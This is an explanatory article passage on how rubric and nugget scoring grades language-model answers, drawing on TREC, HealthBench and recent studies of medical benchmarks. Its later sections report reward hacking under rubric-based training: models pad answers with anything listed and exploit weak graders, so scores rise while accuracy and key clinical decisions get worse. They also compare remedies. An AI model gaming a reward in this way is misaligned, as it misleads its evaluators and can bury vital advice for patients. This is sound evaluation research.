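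Matching human raters doesn't always show that a grader can judge content, either. One of the study's test sets contained answers to questions from a Reddit forum. Each rater matched the rounded average of the others 55 per cent of the time, while the three language models matched the human labels 65 to 72 per cent of the time. But a rule that looked only at whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the labels 68 per cent of the time. Developers should therefore check whether a grader does better than a simple rule like this one.

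## Unlisted points, errors and long answers

Response C scores 50 for stating the overdose and the silence. Unless the rubric says otherwise, the score isn't affected by its sensible point about an antidote or its false claim that the chart was wrong, and more false claims wouldn't change it either.

### Recall and precision

Coverage measures recall, the share of what belongs in an answer that the response contains. Precision is the share of the response's content that belongs in the answer. C's recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

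A feature list is enough to calculate recall, but precision is harder. The grader also has to count every point in C, as with the original Pyramid score, and know which points belong. C makes five points if the ignorance of the staff on duty counts separately from the silence. Its precision is then 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4, if only listed features belong, and 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, if anything true and relevant does.

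### What to do with an unlisted point

The simplest option is to ignore the antidote, as a grader following JFinBench's instructions would. Every response is then scored against the same list, and the grader doesn't need to judge anything the expert hasn't considered. The disadvantage is that respondents get no credit for noticing something the expert missed.

The grader could instead send the point to an expert, who might accept the antidote and reject the claim about the chart. This is fair only if the grader sends every unlisted point from every response. If the expert approves the antidote only for C and adds a mark, C's score rises to 75, while another response that mentioned an antidote less prominently may get no mark for it. The expert also shouldn't see the author's name or the rest of the response.

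The third option is to add the antidote to the list and regrade every response. This again holds all responses to the same list, but A's score drops from 100 to 80 although the answer hasn't changed, and nobody can compare the new scores with those already published. The list also now depends on which models were tested, and a model tested next year may make another good point that none of the first group made.

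TREC's assessors avoided some of this trouble by reading all the systems' answers to a question before they finished its list of nuggets. They marked the answers only after that, so the list could include useful points from any system (Voorhees, *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*). A benchmark's developers can do the same with a sample of responses, then freeze the list and save later suggestions for the next edition.

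### Vital nuggets and a length allowance

TREC's scoring formula also included a rough measure of precision. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes the pilot that introduced it, in which eight systems answered 25 questions such as "What is mold?" and "Who is Colin Powell?". Recall alone would have given a perfect score to a system that returned the entire document collection. The precision measure was rough because assessors could not count all the concepts in an answer. Voorhees gives the example of "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'".

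The solution was to use length. Assessors marked some nuggets as vital and left the others optional. For each nugget it contained, of either kind, an answer earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. The score is then calculated as follows:

- recall R = vital nuggets found ÷ vital nuggets on the list
- precision P = 1 if the answer is within its allowance, and otherwise 1 − (length − allowance) ÷ length, which equals allowance ÷ length
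- F = (β² + 1)PR ÷ (β²P + R)

The number β sets how much more recall counts than precision. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) reports that TREC set β to 5 in 2003 and to 3 in the next two years. Voorhees calls the choice of 5 arbitrary.

Suppose F1 to F4 are vital and the antidote is optional. Responses A and C have 122 and 118 characters, within their allowances of 400 and 300, so both have a precision of 1. A new Response E states all four vital features and mentions the antidote, but it is 2,000 characters long because it also explains how wards store medicines and why honesty matters. Its allowance is 500, so its precision is 500 ÷ 2,000, or 0.25.

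| Response | Recall | Precision | F, β = 1 | F, β = 3 | F, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| E | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

E scores higher than C at both of TREC's settings, but lower when recall and precision count equally. The pilot's results also depended on β. Under the question authors' judgments, a system whose answers averaged 936 characters came first at β = 5, and one whose answers averaged 165 characters came fourth. When Voorhees gave precision more weight, the system with the shorter answers came first.

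The optional nugget never adds to recall. It raises E's length allowance by 100 characters, which increases E's F score at β = 3 from 0.71 to 0.77, but it makes no difference to C, which is already within its allowance. C's false claim about the chart doesn't lower its score for the same reason. The formula penalises length, so a false statement has the same effect on the penalty as a true one of equal length.

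The vital label can also have too much influence. For one TREC question about the F-16 fighter, the only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974, so an answer without that fact scored zero, whatever else it contained. Lin and Demner-Fushman found that the median score was zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. They proposed having several assessors classify each nugget and weighting the nugget by how many called it vital, as in the Pyramid method.

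### Negative points in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, penalises errors directly. It contains 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own physician-written criteria. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a grader decides whether the response meets it. As in *ResearchRubrics*, negative criteria describe faults, and the score for a conversation is the sum of the points for all criteria met, including negative ones, divided by the total positive points available.

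Suppose each feature of the nurse case is worth 5 points, and blaming the chart subtracts 5. C earns 5 + 5 − 5 = 5 of 20 points, a score of 25 out of 100. A response that says only "The chart was wrong" scores −25. HealthBench includes negative scores when it averages across conversations, then limits the mean to the range from 0 to 100.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead turn each negative criterion into a positive one, so a response earns credit for avoiding the error. This raises the total available in the nurse case to 25 points.

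| Response | Deduction for the error | Credit for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| C | 25 | 40 |
| C without the remark about the chart | 50 | 60 |
| Blank page | 0 | 20 |
| "The chart was wrong" | −25 | 0 |

A blank answer scores 20 in the last column because it contains no errors. The deduction is easier to interpret, since a response gets a positive score only by identifying something.

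The deduction can also reflect how dangerous the mistake is. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, one safety criterion adds 6 points if the response passes and subtracts 5 if it fails, while failing a formatting criterion subtracts only 1.

An expert has to foresee the error, and few would expect someone to blame the chart in the nurse case. A general criterion such as "makes a false claim" would catch it, but would deduct the same number of points for one false claim as for ten, and the grader would need to know what is true. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that an expert can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it can mislead. They used a language model to classify the criteria in RubricHub, a large collection written by models, and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded including something and 8.6 per cent concerned errors or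 unwanted content. In HealthBench the shares were 76.1 and 22.5 per cent.

### How much length helps

A longer answer has more chances to include a listed feature. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system made of several cooperating models, reports average rubric scores by length for the system's 525 answers to HealthBench Professional. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71, so most of the gain came by 3,000 characters. These averages don't prove that length raised the scores, because the short answers may have been to different kinds of question, but *MDIA* also reports that very short answers left out required content.

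Comparing shorter and longer answers to the same questions can rule out differences between questions as the reason longer answers score higher. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max give concise, default and detailed answers to the same 406 clinical cases. They estimated how scores rose with length and used the estimate to adjust the scores of ten models. They caution that the adjustment doesn't remove the influence of length. Asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, and the other eight models may respond differently.

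HealthBench Professional subtracts a fixed 2.94 points on the 100-point scale for every 1,000 characters in an answer beyond 2,000, according to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). The report applies a steeper rate, 7.84 points, to HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult questions. On that set, KMed-31B, a medical model whose answers averaged about 4,100 characters, scored 25.25 after adjustment, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 1,700 characters, scored 41.21. Without the adjustment, KMed-31B would rank above Sol, scoring about 42 to Sol's 39 or so.

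Sol gained from the length adjustment because the formula adds points to answers under 2,000 characters. Applied literally, the formula would give an empty answer almost 16 points on HealthBench Hard and 6 on HealthBench Professional. Developers can prevent this by adjusting the scores of only those answers that exceed 2,000 characters.

Such a deduction does little to discourage guessing. In the nurse case, supplying a missing feature adds 25 points, while another 100-character sentence loses 0.29 points at the lower rate and 0.78 at the higher one. Adding a one-sentence guess therefore raises the expected score if its chance of supplying a missing feature is more than about 1 per cent at the lower rate, or 3 per cent at the higher one.

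The deduction also applies equally to padding and content. It is the same for a sentence about the overdose as for an equally long one about storing medicines, so an answer that needs to be long loses points for its necessary parts. Some long answers do contain a lot that could be cut, though. *MDIA*'s developers added a length target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the average fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789. The score rose, but a cut of that size adds 4.7 points under the adjustment even if coverage doesn't change. The experts who answered WHBench's questions averaged only 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500.

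### When coverage becomes a training reward

Training a model on its coverage scores makes the incentive to add more much stronger, because it makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If mentioning a point on a hidden list can earn credit and mentioning anything else loses little, the model can learn to mention everything that might be on the list. Graders in Borges and colleagues' 2024 study of engineering courses had already noticed answers padded with anything relevant.

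Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions with RubricHub criteria. A fairly accurate grader, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied the rewards. Three stronger models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 questions. They rated the trained model's answers higher on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but rated the original's higher on 78.4 per cent without it.

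The judges' ratings without the rubric suggest why. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which somewhat favoured the original model. No people took part in this comparison either.

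When the grader is weak, the model also learns to produce answers that the grader wrongly credits. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the share of newly earned medical credits that all three judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Across all the runs, the wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size: those the answer met only in part, those it implied without stating, and those for which it made a related but different point.

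*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested another small model, Qwen3-4B, on two sets of HealthBench criteria before and after training it on RubricHub's medical criteria. The model's coverage of the criteria written for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the criteria physicians had agreed on, which check whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in a long text.

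The researchers could see the incentive before training began. They edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and regraded them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The damage varies by subject. In the same study, two judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66 per cent of comparisons and the other in 94, but both almost always preferred the trained model's creative and other writing. Training on rubrics doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), it shortened the average answer from 683 tokens to 364 with the researchers' own rubrics and to 425 with human-written ones. The researchers warn that a short answer can still exploit a rubric.

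### Attempts to prevent padding

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies in *Eat Your Precision* by training the same model on the same medical questions as Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-5.4 evaluated the results. Precision here is the share of sentences that it judged both necessary and correct. The last column shows how often it preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

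| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Characters | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage alone | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 |
| Coverage, with new criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6 |
| Coverage, with general criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 |
| Coverage, with more weight on things to avoid | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5 |
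| Overall preference over the original answer | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 |

Putting more weight on things to avoid barely helped. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a worse result in *RubricHub*, where a larger model scored 63.2 on HealthBench when trained with negative criteria and 66.2 when trained without them. They attribute the drop to graders' poor accuracy on negative criteria. But HealthBench mostly gives points for what an answer includes, so its scores may not reflect some of the benefit.

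Adding criteria to the list during training helped a little more. After each step, a model compared new answers with the original model's and wrote the extra criteria. Recall reached its highest level, but the answers were still more than three times as long as the original model's.

Hiding the list offers little protection. The models in these experiments never saw the criteria for the questions they were answering, and the evaluations used new questions, but the models could still learn what medical rubrics usually reward. Hidden criteria are more useful for detecting the problem, as the physicians' criteria were in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, provided nobody trains on them.

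The same study halved the maximum answer length, which made answers 42 per cent shorter. The shorter answers left out some listed content, lowering coverage from 32.1 to 30.4. They were hardly more appropriate, scoring 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, up from 26.0.

Grouping the criteria worked better. When the model earned credit only for meeting every criterion in a group, it scored 34.9 on the physicians' criteria and 33.8 on coverage. It could no longer make up for a missed decision with an easy point from the same group. Having the grader give one overall score for the whole list did about as well, with 36.7 on the physicians' criteria and 34.9 on coverage. Both scores on the physicians' criteria are still far below the untrained model's 54.1, so adding up separate points can't be the only cause of the drop.

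Ryu and colleagues' combined reward did best in their comparison. A grader matches each sentence to the features it helps cover and checks whether the sentence is true. A sentence that contributes too little counts as unnecessary, and sentences about the same feature share the credit. The reward is the F score of recall and precision, with β = 1 in the last row of the table. The combined reward also did well when GPT-5.4 used different instructions for choosing the better answer.

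However, this reward brings back the problem of the unlisted point when applied to C. Only the first of C's three sentences covers a listed feature, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and the F score is 0.40. Without the last two sentences, the F score would be 0.67. Adding back either one alone reduces it to 0.50, so mentioning the antidote lowers the score as much as making the false claim about the chart. A model trained this way on an incomplete list would learn to leave out good advice that the expert forgot. To avoid that, the grader would have to accept a true and useful sentence even when it matches nothing on the list. Judging necessity is already difficult with the list. The grader's verdicts correlated at only 0.53 with those of three stronger models.
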